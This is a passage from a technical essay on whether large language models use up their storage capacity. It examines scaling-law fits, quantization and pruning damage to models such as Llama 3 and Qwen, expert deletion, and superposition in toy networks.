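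Passing the test does not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive law to four published sets of runs by the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated the fits to 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the difference arose because the standard procedure did not always find the best fit, but they show on artificial data that near-perfect fits can diverge just as widely. Llama 3 8B took about 55 times as much compute as the largest run in the recovered Chinchilla data, so applying a law fitted to those runs also requires extrapolation. The weights of 0.71 to 0.92 are therefore best read as "mostly size".

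### Does a large parameter term mean the network is full?

Even a perfectly measured parameter term would not show why larger networks predict better. A larger network can store more information, but it also does more arithmetic on every token and can represent functions that a smaller one cannot.

Huang and colleagues' experiments with latent feedback partly separate these possibilities. Feeding final-layer states back into the input leaves the network's size almost unchanged, so the network can store almost nothing extra. But in 85% of training updates, it processes the text twice with the same weights. Its losses fit the law as if it had about 14% more parameters. Huang and colleagues cite other scaling laws, for networks that run their layers several times on each token, that also count the extra passes as parameters.

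Part of the shortage of parameters described by these laws is therefore a shortage of processing, though the experiment doesn't show how large a part. Under the same law, an ordinary network enlarged to use the same training compute would do better still, with both more storage and more processing. Reusing weights is itself a kind of compression, since the same numbers do two jobs, but here the designers built in the reuse and the network did not learn it during training.

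At the other extreme, a network can also gain from size without being full. In double descent, a larger network can do better even when the smaller one already fits its training data perfectly, so the smaller one can be parameter-limited while having parameters to spare. Double descent is unlikely to explain the gains from size in models like Llama 3 8B, whose loss on their training text stays far above zero, but it means that a gain from size has to be interpreted together with the storage budget.

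Combining the two gives an estimate of how much each bit of added capacity lowers the loss. At 3.6 bits per parameter, doubling Llama 3 8B would add about 29 billion bits of storage. With the replication's constants, it would lower the loss by 0.037 nats, or 0.054 bits, on each of 15 trillion tokens, for a total of about 800 billion bits. That is roughly 28 bits of loss for each added bit of capacity, or about 56 under the coupled law. Memorizing a passage that appears once lowers the loss by at most one bit for each bit stored, so the new capacity would have to hold information that is useful dozens of times, or the gain would have to come from better processing.

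Doubling GPT-3, by contrast, would have added 630 billion bits of capacity and saved about 5.5 billion bits over its 300 billion training tokens, less than a hundredth of a bit for each bit added. GPT-3 also had a positive parameter term, of about 0.06 nats, but extra capacity would barely have helped it fit its training text. By this measure, an added bit of capacity saves about 3,000 times as many bits for Llama 3 8B as it would have for GPT-3. Both estimates extrapolate the Chinchilla law beyond the runs it was fitted to, in model size for GPT-3 and in amount of text for Llama 3 8B, but a tenfold error in either would not close the gap.

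### What sets the exponent

The exponent α determines how quickly the parameter term falls as networks grow. Explaining its value would also suggest what the added parameters do.

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's abilities consist of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that training picks up the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that the usefulness of the skill ranked *r* falls as 1/*r*^(α+1). A network with room for only the top *n* skills then misses the combined usefulness of the rest, which falls roughly as 1/*n*^α. If *n* grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this gives the parameter term of the scaling law. With α at 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces this term by about 21%. On this theory, the term is the combined usefulness of the skills that did not fit, and it does not show whether those skills are general procedures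 or narrow facts.

According to Kricheli and colleagues, Bahri and colleagues instead link the exponents to the structure of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which real data lie. In one regime, a network with more parameters resolves that surface more finely, much as a denser grid of points traces a curve better. Halving the spacing of a grid in *m* dimensions takes 2^*m* times as many points, so the loss falls more slowly when the data have more dimensions. Extra parameters would then mostly refine a function the network already roughly has, without necessarily adding new skills. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a related result on approximation, which gives an exponent of 1/2 for networks with two layers, and they measured 0.34 in transformers. Another account attributes the exponent to features sharing too few dimensions and makes predictions about the inside of a network's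 layers.

The measured exponents are not yet enough to decide between these theories. In the additive law, α is about 0.35. In Skaling, the corresponding value for very large amounts of text is α × *k*, which is 0.13 on the Farseer runs and 0.23 on Videau and colleagues' own runs. Huang and colleagues get 0.11 when they leave out embeddings and 0.24 when they count every parameter.

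## Removing precision and weights to look for slack

A scaling law estimates how much better a larger network would predict, but not whether the current network uses all the storage capacity of its weights. To test this, researchers remove part of what a trained network's weights hold and measure how much its loss rises. They can store every weight in fewer bits (quantization) or set some weights to zero (pruning). If the network has spare capacity, its loss should rise little either way. There are many results because developers use both methods to make models cheaper to run, but few of the experimenters were studying storage capacity.

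### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLaMA3 Quantization*, set out the standard way to round weights to *N* bits:

1. Take a group of weights, often 128 of them, and find the smallest and the largest.
2. Divide the range between them by 2^*N* − 1 to get the step size, Δ.
3. Divide each weight by Δ, round to the nearest whole number, and add an offset that brings the smallest weight to 0.
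4. Store these whole numbers, together with Δ and the offset. To run the network, subtract the offset and multiply by Δ.

Four bits allow 16 codes. If the weights in a group run from −0.60 to 0.90, the step is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the offset is 6. Two bits allow only four codes, so the step for the same range is 0.5.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | 2-bit code | Restored from 2 bits |
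|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.13 | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.0 |

A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the last weight were 9 instead of 0.9, the 4-bit step would be 0.64, and three of the other four weights would round to zero. Using small groups, each with its own step, limits this problem.

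Better methods use sample text to decide how to round. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. AWQ first rescales the weights to protect those that multiply large inputs.

### Damage and training length

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained networks of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, reaching ratios of about 1,000 tokens per parameter. They then rounded the weights with GPTQ. The rise in loss followed

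δ = *C* × (*D*^γ_D / *N*^γ_N) × e^(−*P*/γ),

where *D* and *N* are training tokens and parameters as before, *P* is the number of bits kept per weight, and the rest are fitted constants. The two exponents γ_D and γ_N came out similar, so the damage depended roughly on tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplied it by a constant factor. At the highest ratios and lowest precisions, extra training text even made the rounded network worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so that disturbing them does more harm.

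Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They used Pythia, a suite of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, and rounded 20 snapshots of each of six models to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their fit was

δ = 0.017 × *D*^0.525 / (*N*^0.226 × *P*^5.50).

By this formula, doubling the training text raises the damage by 44%, doubling the network lowers it by 14%, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by nearly five. Rounding the 12-billion-parameter model to 3 bits did almost no damage until the model had read about 100 billion tokens, or 8 per parameter. The paper proposes using the damage as a gauge, since a network that loses nothing when rounded to low precision is probably undertrained.

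The formula does not extrapolate well. It predicts that Llama 3 8B's loss will rise by about 0.40 nats at 4 bits, but Huang, Zheng and colleagues, using the same rounding method (GPTQ), measured rises between 0.04 and 0.31, depending on the test text and how they grouped the weights. The Pythia snapshots stop at 206 billion training tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 70 times as many.

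Huang, Zheng and colleagues also tested older Llama models, which allows a comparison across generations. The table gives the rise in loss on web text, in nats per token, calculated from their perplexity scores.

| Method and precision | Llama 2 7B (about 290 tokens per parameter) | Llama 3 8B (1,900) | Llama 3 70B (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Plain rounding, 3 bits | 0.18 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
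| GPTQ, 3 bits | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Llama 3 8B degraded more than Llama 2 7B under every method, as we would expect if training on more tokens per parameter uses up a network's spare capacity. But Llama 3 70B also degraded more than Llama 2 7B, even though it was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Llama 3 cuts text into somewhat longer tokens, which slightly inflates its losses per token, but far too little to explain an eightfold difference at 4 bits. Something besides tokens per parameter must differ between the generations.

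### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually keep it high for most of training and lower it toward the end, which lets the weights settle.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded the weights of hundreds of snapshots from six families of open models. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it over the last trillion. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell. The unrounded model's loss dropped at the same time.

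They then trained their own 160-million-parameter networks on about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding did about the same damage to each network. When they used Kumar and colleagues' schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually through the whole run, damage again grew with the amount of training text. In a 70-million-parameter network it grew under both schedules, though more slowly with the late drop. So the schedule explains much of the earlier result, but probably not all of it.

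A simple approximation shows why the schedule matters. Near the end of training, if rounding shifts the weights by a vector Δ, the loss rises by about

½ Δᵀ*H*Δ,

where *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Rounding to fewer bits makes Δ larger, while a sharper curve makes the same Δ cost more. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the curvature jumped when the learning rate fell, in step with the damage. While training steps are large, they keep jostling the weights, and the network can't come to rely on digits finer than the jostling.

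In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the curvature directly. They trained pairs of 60-million-parameter networks on the same text, one with a standard optimizer and the other with a method that favors flatter regions of the loss. At the largest training budgets, up to 3,200 tokens per parameter, rounding to 4 bits degraded the flatter networks two to three times less, although their loss before rounding was similar or slightly worse. In an existing 1-billion-parameter model, training with the second method for a final 50 billion tokens cut the drop in benchmark scores from 4-bit rounding by 40%.

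Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data to about the same loss, can therefore differ threefold in their sensitivity to rounding. It seems unlikely that one is three times fuller than the other. The storage budget also suggests that sensitivity to rounding depends on more than how full a network is. At 3.6 bits per parameter, SmolLM3 can hold about 11 billion bits, which is the unpredictable content of 5 or 6 billion tokens. If it fills up at all, it should do so within the first thousandth of its training, so any much later rise in the damage from rounding must have another cause. A full network may keep replacing less useful contents with more useful ones, so that the same rounding destroys more useful information. The learning rate alone may also explain the rise.

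### Networks trained with three-valued weights

Rounding weights after training is a harsh test because training can no longer adjust them to compensate. BitNet, a method from Microsoft researchers, builds the rounding into training. It keeps an ordinary-precision copy of every weight, but rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale, whenever the network makes a prediction. Gradient descent then updates the precise copy as though no rounding had happened. After training, the developers discard the precise copies. A weight with three possible values holds at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

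In April 2025 the same group released a BitNet model with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and reported benchmark scores comparable to those of ordinary open models of its size. Ordinary networks clearly don't need 16-bit storage, but this result doesn't show that they have unused capacity. If an ordinary network uses 3.6 bits per parameter and BitNet uses all of its 1.58, BitNet is equivalent to an ordinary network a little under half its size. Under the replicated Chinchilla constants, cutting a 2-billion-parameter network by that much would raise its loss by about 0.09 nats, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a comparison between models trained on different text.

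Kumar and colleagues treat precision in the same way, as something that can stand in for parameters. In their fit, a network trained with *P*-bit weights behaves like one with

*N*_eff = *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))

parameters at full precision. They predict that training below 4 bits would require more than four times as many parameters to reach the same loss. That seems to contradict BitNet, but their prediction covers networks in which the internal activity is as coarse as the weights, and BitNet keeps its activity at 8 bits. They also acknowledge that changes of architecture, which they did not allow, can close much of the gap.

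*pQuant* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a BitNet model of the same size. For each weight in the last feed-forward layer, it estimates how much the layer's output would change if that weight were zero. In the Llama model, some regions were far more sensitive than others. In BitNet, sensitivity was nearly uniform. We would expect this result, which covers one layer of each model, if coarse weights force a network to spread its contents evenly, leaving few idle weights to remove.

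### Deleting weights

To prune a network, researchers score every weight, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and measure the loss again. Scoring weights by size works poorly because it ignores their inputs. A weight of 0.02 with an input of about 50 contributes about 1 to the sum, while a weight of 0.31 with an input of about 1 contributes about 0.31.

Wanda, a method from 2023, therefore scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. SparseGPT, from the same year, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does when it rounds. SparseGPT removed half the weights of OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, with hardly any change in perplexity. Meta had trained OPT-175B on only 180 billion tokens, about one per parameter, so the result is weaker evidence about language models in general than many readers took it to be. When Wanda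 removed half the weights of the first Llama 7B, which was trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, perplexity rose from about 5.7 to 7.3, an increase in loss of about 0.25 nats per token.

The replicated Chinchilla constants predict that training a network half the size of Llama 7B would raise the loss by about 0.05 nats. Deleting half the weights after training raises it about five times as much, because the remaining weights were trained to work with the deleted ones. One-shot pruning therefore overstates how much a network needs its parameters, just as a small average increase in loss can understate it.

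Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026) combined both kinds of removal on much larger models in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*. They rounded the experts of three mixture-of-experts models to 4 bits, then deleted half of the experts' weights. The table shows how much of each model's average accuracy on six benchmarks remained.

| Model | 4 bits, all weights | 4 bits, half the weights, SparseGPT with GPTQ | 4 bits, half the weights, best method |
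|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | 99.4% | 89.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 98.4% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 98.8% | 83.4% | 89.3% |

The first column is weak evidence of slack in Kimi-K2.5, because Moonshot AI distributes that model in 4-bit form. The other two columns show real damage to every model, with the most damage to the smallest. The best method also spends much longer optimizing the remaining weights, and it recovered up to two-thirds of what SparseGPT with GPTQ had lost. The apparent amount of slack therefore depends as much on the method as on the model.

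The losses were uneven across the benchmarks behind these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5's score fell from 85.1% to 71.7% with the best method and to 49.8% with SparseGPT and GPTQ. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, its score fell only from 89.5% to 87.0% and 85.7%, respectively.

### The cost of the mask

A pruned network also takes up more space than its remaining weights, because it has to be stored with a mask, a record of which weights are missing. If half the weights are removed in no particular pattern, the mask needs about 1 bit for each original weight. A network with 4-bit weights then shrinks from 4 bits per original weight to about 3, not 2.

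Lee and colleagues used a regular pattern that NVIDIA's chips can process quickly. It divides every eight weights into four neighboring pairs and keeps two of the pairs. There are six ways to choose them, so the mask needs at least log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per eight weights. Such patterns reduce the storage the mask needs, but they force the method to delete some useful weights and keep some useless ones.

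Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image classifier with random, untrained weights contains a subset of connections that classifies about as well as a smaller trained network. Finding that subset is a form of training, and the mask, which records the connections to keep, holds everything learned.

### Deleting experts and layers

Researchers can delete whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model, which needs no mask. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) ran sample text through each model and ranked experts by the average size of their contribution on the tokens that reached them. Averaging over only those tokens protects experts that are rarely used but important when they are. The researchers deleted the lowest-ranked quarter or half in each layer, without retraining. The table gives scores in percent.

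| Test | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters: intact | Quarter deleted | Half deleted | Kimi-K2, 1 trillion: intact | Quarter deleted | Half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding tasks | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 26.3 | 16.4 |

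Kimi-K2 can lose half its experts and still code well, but losing a quarter harms its tool use. This is partly because Lasby and colleagues included code in the sample text they used to choose which experts to keep. When they used general web text instead, in tests on smaller models, coding accuracy collapsed, in several cases to zero. An expert that seems idle on one sample of text may therefore be needed for another.

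Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, applied the same method to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, using a web-hosting company's own tasks. With half its experts removed, the model kept 99% of its average score on three tasks with short answers, such as sorting products into categories, but only 70% on two writing tasks. Its marketing emails often had broken layouts or ran on without stopping. Tests in which a model only picks an answer can therefore miss losses in its writing.

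In 2024, Gromov and colleagues had also found that networks could lose entire layers with little loss of accuracy. They deleted blocks of consecutive layers from the deeper part of each network, where the layers changed their input least, and then briefly fine-tuned what remained. Llama 2 70B could lose nearly half its layers before its accuracy on question answering fell sharply. They suggested that training may not make good use of the deeper layers, or that the earlier layers may hold most of the knowledge that the questions test. Their main tests were question answering, a kind of test on which the later studies of experts found small losses.

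Fine-tuning complicates such results further because it teaches the remaining layers to do some of the deleted layers' work. A repaired network therefore doesn't prove that the deleted layers were unused. The amount of repair possible also varies. *TraceNAS* (2026) describes cutting Llama 2 7B from 6.7 to 2.7 billion parameters and retraining it. Its average score over eight tests was 70.2 before the cut. After retraining on 10 billion tokens it was 60.7, after 20 billion 62.8, and after 50 billion 63.1, so the gains had nearly stopped about 7 points below the original score.

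Fine-tuning can also lower a rounded network's accuracy. Huang, Zheng and colleagues rounded models to 4 bits and then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on a general collection of instructions. On MMLU, the first Llama 7B scored 34.6% originally, 35.1% after rounding and 38.4% after fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B fell from 64.8% to 62.5% after rounding, and to 56.7% after fine-tuning. The researchers think Llama 3 had already learned so much in pretraining that it could gain nothing from a small data set. If so, when fine-tuning can restore a network, its training probably left a lot to learn.

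Weights that a finished network doesn't need may still have been necessary during training. Frankle and Carbin found in 2019 that they could prune most of an image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and train this small network to the full network's accuracy. The small network did worse when it started from new random values. A larger network gives gradient descent more starting points, some of which turn out to be good. Finding removable weights after training therefore doesn't show that a smaller network would have learned as much.

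### What a small rise in loss can hide

A rounded or pruned model can lose a great many rare facts while its perplexity hardly changes, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Even if Llama 3 8B's entire capacity held passages that appear once in its training data, the storage budget implies that erasing them all would raise its loss by only about 0.002 bits per token, and its perplexity from 9.20 to about 9.21.

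*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) reviews evidence that compression does this kind of harm. Studies have found that performance drops more on rare examples, tasks that depend on factual knowledge, and less widely used languages. In one study it cites, rounding a 2-billion-parameter model to 7 bits slightly improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the internal features that the researchers could identify.

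*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rare features survived pruning better than common ones in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. However, only 2 to 4% of the features its method identified matched between runs, so the result is a weak reason to doubt the losses on rare facts.

When some of a network's components are damaged, the rest can also make up for part or all of the loss before it reaches the output. Gupta and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". A small set of components copies the name from earlier in the sentence. The researchers disabled enough of them to remove a fixed amount of support for the right name. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, but in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, about three-quarters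 of the loss remained.

Much of the difference came from components that normally hold the right name's score down. The small model had more of this suppression, which eased when support for that name weakened. A small loss at the output therefore doesn't show that the disabled parts were idle. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, about 730 per parameter for the small one and 25 for the large one. If resistance to damage measured spare room, the small model should have been more fragile. Ouyang and colleagues found that larger Pythia models lose less on average when rounded, so which size holds up better depends on whether one measures average loss at a given precision or one skill after a given amount of damage.

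### Reading a damage curve

The useful quantity is how much the total loss rises for each bit removed. The estimates here are for Llama 3 8B rounded with AWQ, and they assume that its loss rises as much on its training text as on the web text that Huang, Zheng and colleagues tested. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 removes 96 billion bits and adds 0.03 bits of loss per token. Over 15 trillion tokens, that is about 5 bits of loss for each bit removed. Going from 4 bits to 3 removes only 8 billion more and adds 0.30 bits per token, or about 570 bits of loss for each bit removed. The second figure overestimates how much a bit of capacity reduces the loss, since the network can't rearrange what it has learned when it is rounded. But the loss starts to rise much faster between 4 bits and 3, close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that transformers can store when they memorize random strings.

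A network using its full capacity should therefore survive rounding to 4 bits and begin to fail below that, and most recent models do roughly this. For example, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 at 1 to 8 bits in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* and found that it held up at moderate precision and degraded noticeably at the lowest. Surviving 4 bits shows that the last 12 bits of each weight did little, but not how much the first four did. A network with spare capacity would behave like the Pythia snapshots from early in training, which lose almost nothing even at 3 bits, or like OPT-175B, which loses little when half its weights are removed.

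The flat part of a curve should count as slack only if performance also holds up on tests of rare facts and of writing, with no retraining and with the mask counted in the model's size. Few published results meet all these conditions. Large mixture-of-experts models come closest on some tasks, which fits with their low ratio of tokens to total parameters, but fall short on others. One model can show both patterns because its weights serve different purposes. The last digits of a weight may be unnecessary even though the weight itself is essential, and an expert that is useless for writing code may store the facts needed for an exam question.

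## Crowded representations as a sign of limited width

Rounding and pruning test a network by damaging it. A shortage of capacity might also be visible in how the layers of an undamaged network represent their input.

A transformer carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. The length of the list is the network's width, or number of dimensions, which is a few thousand in a large language model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible lists, and that a layer marks the feature as present by adding some of that direction to the stream. A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing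 more than *m* features by letting their directions overlap.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which superposition occurs. Its input *x* has *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the input into *m* numbers and then tries to recover it:

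*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

*W* is a matrix of weights, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss sums the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance *I*.

The column *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*. Suppose that only feature *i* is active, with strength *x*, and that the offsets are zero. The loss is then

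*I*ᵢ(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)²*x*² + Σ *I*ⱼ max(0, *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²*x*²,

where the sum runs over all the other features *j*. The part before the sum is the cost of representing feature *i* badly or not at all. The sum is the interference, the false signal that feature *i* produces at every feature whose direction partly agrees with its own. If there are at least as many dimensions as features, the network can give each feature its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and the whole expression is zero. With fewer dimensions, it has to drop features or accept interference.

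Whether sharing a dimension between features gives a lower loss than reserving it for one depends on how often the features are active together. A network with one dimension and two equally important features shows this. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is active. If the network gives the dimension to one feature, its best output for the other is that feature's average value, for a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The network can instead point the two features in opposite directions. When only one is active, ReLU removes the negative signal at the other, and the recovery is perfect. When both are active, which happens with probability *p*², they partly cancel and the average loss is 1/3, so the overall loss is *p*²/3.

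| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if it overlaps them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Overlapping is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time, and at least nine times better when features are rare.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network representing five features of unequal importance in two dimensions kept more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

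The pentagon is only slightly better than the pairs. Suppose the five features matter equally and exactly one is active. Keeping two features loses the signal 3/5 of the time, and keeping four, as pairs, loses it 1/5 of the time. The pentagon keeps all five, but each of the active feature's two neighbors, 72 degrees away, picks up 31% of its signal. The two far corners get a negative signal, which ReLU removes. The squared error from interference is therefore 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the pairs. A slightly negative offset reduces it a little further. Because the advantage is so small, the pentagon is better only if features are rarely active together. At 80% sparsity, two or more of the five are active in 26% of inputs, compared with 8% at 90% sparsity.

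Without the ReLU, the network always kept only the most important features, one per dimension. Superposition needs some way to filter out small false signals. It becomes much easier in high dimensions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension.

A layer with room for every feature gains nothing by overlapping them, so overlap suggests that the layer ran out of room. Linda Linsefors (2026) reasons this way in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects such compression only in networks at or close to full capacity, and sees no need for it in a network that is big enough.

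### A loss that falls as one over width

If crowding raises a network's loss, widening the network should reduce the added loss in a predictable way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out this prediction in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* and compared it with open models. They used nearly the same toy network with up to 10,240 features, some far more common than others. They controlled the crowding through weight decay, which in their setup pushed the feature vectors either toward length zero, so the network dropped most features, or toward length one, so it kept them all.

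When the network dropped features, its loss was almost exactly proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. If feature frequencies fall steeply enough as a power of rank, the loss falls as a power of the width, by the same calculation as in Michaud and colleagues' theory of scaling, with features in place of skills. With other frequency patterns, the loss need not follow a power law.

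When the network kept every feature, the loss came from overlaps. If *ν* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

κ = √((*ν* − *m*)/(*m*(*ν* − 1))),

which is close to 1/√*m* when *ν* is much larger than *m*. Interference depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/*m*. With 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, κ is about 0.015 and its square about 0.00023. Doubling the width cuts the square to about 0.00011. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent near 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies. It rose only when the frequencies were very uneven. At equal width, networks that overlapped more features also had lower losses, so interference was a price worth paying.

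In real networks, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matching row of the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activity into predictions. They examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. As width *m* grew, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models from the published scaling law.

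The match on overlaps is less impressive than it looks, because directions chosen at random in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The measurement shows mainly that the rows are well spread out. The crowding was certain before training began, because the designers had given these models vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. A network with the same vocabulary and width would have an equally crowded output matrix even if it had far more storage than its training text required.

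The match on loss is better evidence, but it depends on how one fits the loss. The Chinchilla figure is the exponent for parameters, 0.35, multiplied by 2.52, because the number of parameters in those models grows as the width to the power 2.52. The newer coupled scaling laws have a parameter exponent between 0.11 and 0.24, which converts to 0.3 to 0.6 in the same way. Developers also tend to add layers as they widen a network, so a wider network processes each token more. Liu and colleagues expect this processing to account for a similar share of the loss. They also note that models above 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mostly in depth, where their theory makes no prediction.

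### Tasks that outnumber parameters

Since the toy networks represent features in a layer's activity, their crowding concerns width. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, applied the same geometry to the parameters themselves. In their Geometry model, every task has a direction *t*ᵢ in the space of all the network's parameters. If training moves the parameters from θ₀ to θ, the network's skill at task *i* is

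*s*ᵢ = (θ − θ₀)·*t*ᵢ,

where 1 means full mastery, and the loss is the sum of (1 − *s*ᵢ)² over the tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. If there are no more tasks than parameters, the directions can all be perpendicular, and training can master every task without disturbing the others. With more tasks than parameters, the directions have to overlap. Setting every skill to 1 then means satisfying more independent conditions than there are numbers to adjust, so some loss remains.

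Overlap does more harm in a network's parameters than in a layer's activity. Two features that share a dimension interfere only when both are active, but two tasks that share parameters always interfere, because the network uses the same weights for every input. Sparsity therefore helps only in that rare tasks count for less in the loss.

The model shows how a shortage of parameters would produce overlapping skills, but it can't show that real networks have such a shortage. It also draws the task directions at random, so the tasks have no shared procedure for training to find. One of its results shows that training curves can suggest a shortage where there is none. In a network with 1,000 parameters and only two tasks, trained with an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, the rarer task began to improve quickly only after the common one was finished. The two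 tasks had been competing for the optimizer's steps, even though the network had room for hundreds more tasks.

### Crowded layers with slack weights

Ordinary networks can also differ in parameter count without differing in width. Two networks 4,000 dimensions wide, one with 10 layers and the other with 100, have equally crowded residual streams, but the deeper one has about ten times as many weights in its layers. The toy network in Liu, Liu and Gore's experiments was short only of width. It saw freshly generated data at every step, so it had no training set to memorize and could not have run out of storage for one.

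Width mainly limits how many features can be active at once. If *k* features are active at equal strength and their directions in *m* dimensions are random, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(*k*/*m*), relative to a true signal of 1. In 4,000 dimensions, 40 active features produce noise of about 0.1, and 1,000 produce noise of about 0.5. A network can represent millions of features and still read them clearly, as long as few are active on any one token.

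A network's weights limit how many features it can learn. In theory, a space of *m* dimensions can hold up to *m*(*m* + 1)/2 directions with every pair overlapping by only about 1/√*m*, which for 4,000 dimensions is 8 million directions. Writing each one into the residual stream with separate weights would take 8 million × 4,000, or 32 billion weights, four times as many as Llama 3 8B has. Real networks can build some features out of the same weights, so they need fewer. But the estimate suggests that an overtrained network would run out of weights well before it ran out of directions.

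Overlap also depends on training. When Liu, Liu and Gore changed only the weight decay, networks with the same width and the same features went from representing nearly all of the features to representing about one per dimension. Two layers equally short of dimensions can therefore differ greatly in how much their features overlap, and a layer with little overlap may have dropped the features that didn't fit.

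Features are also hard to count because the usual count assumes that each is a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that produced four different behaviors when added to a language model's activity at four different strengths. In another test, two vectors each produced one behavior, and their sum produced an unrelated third. If a direction can stand for several things depending on its strength, a layer may hold more features than a count of its directions suggests.

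### Neurons that respond to several things

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed direction back, scaled by that number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this, since a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must share neurons among features.

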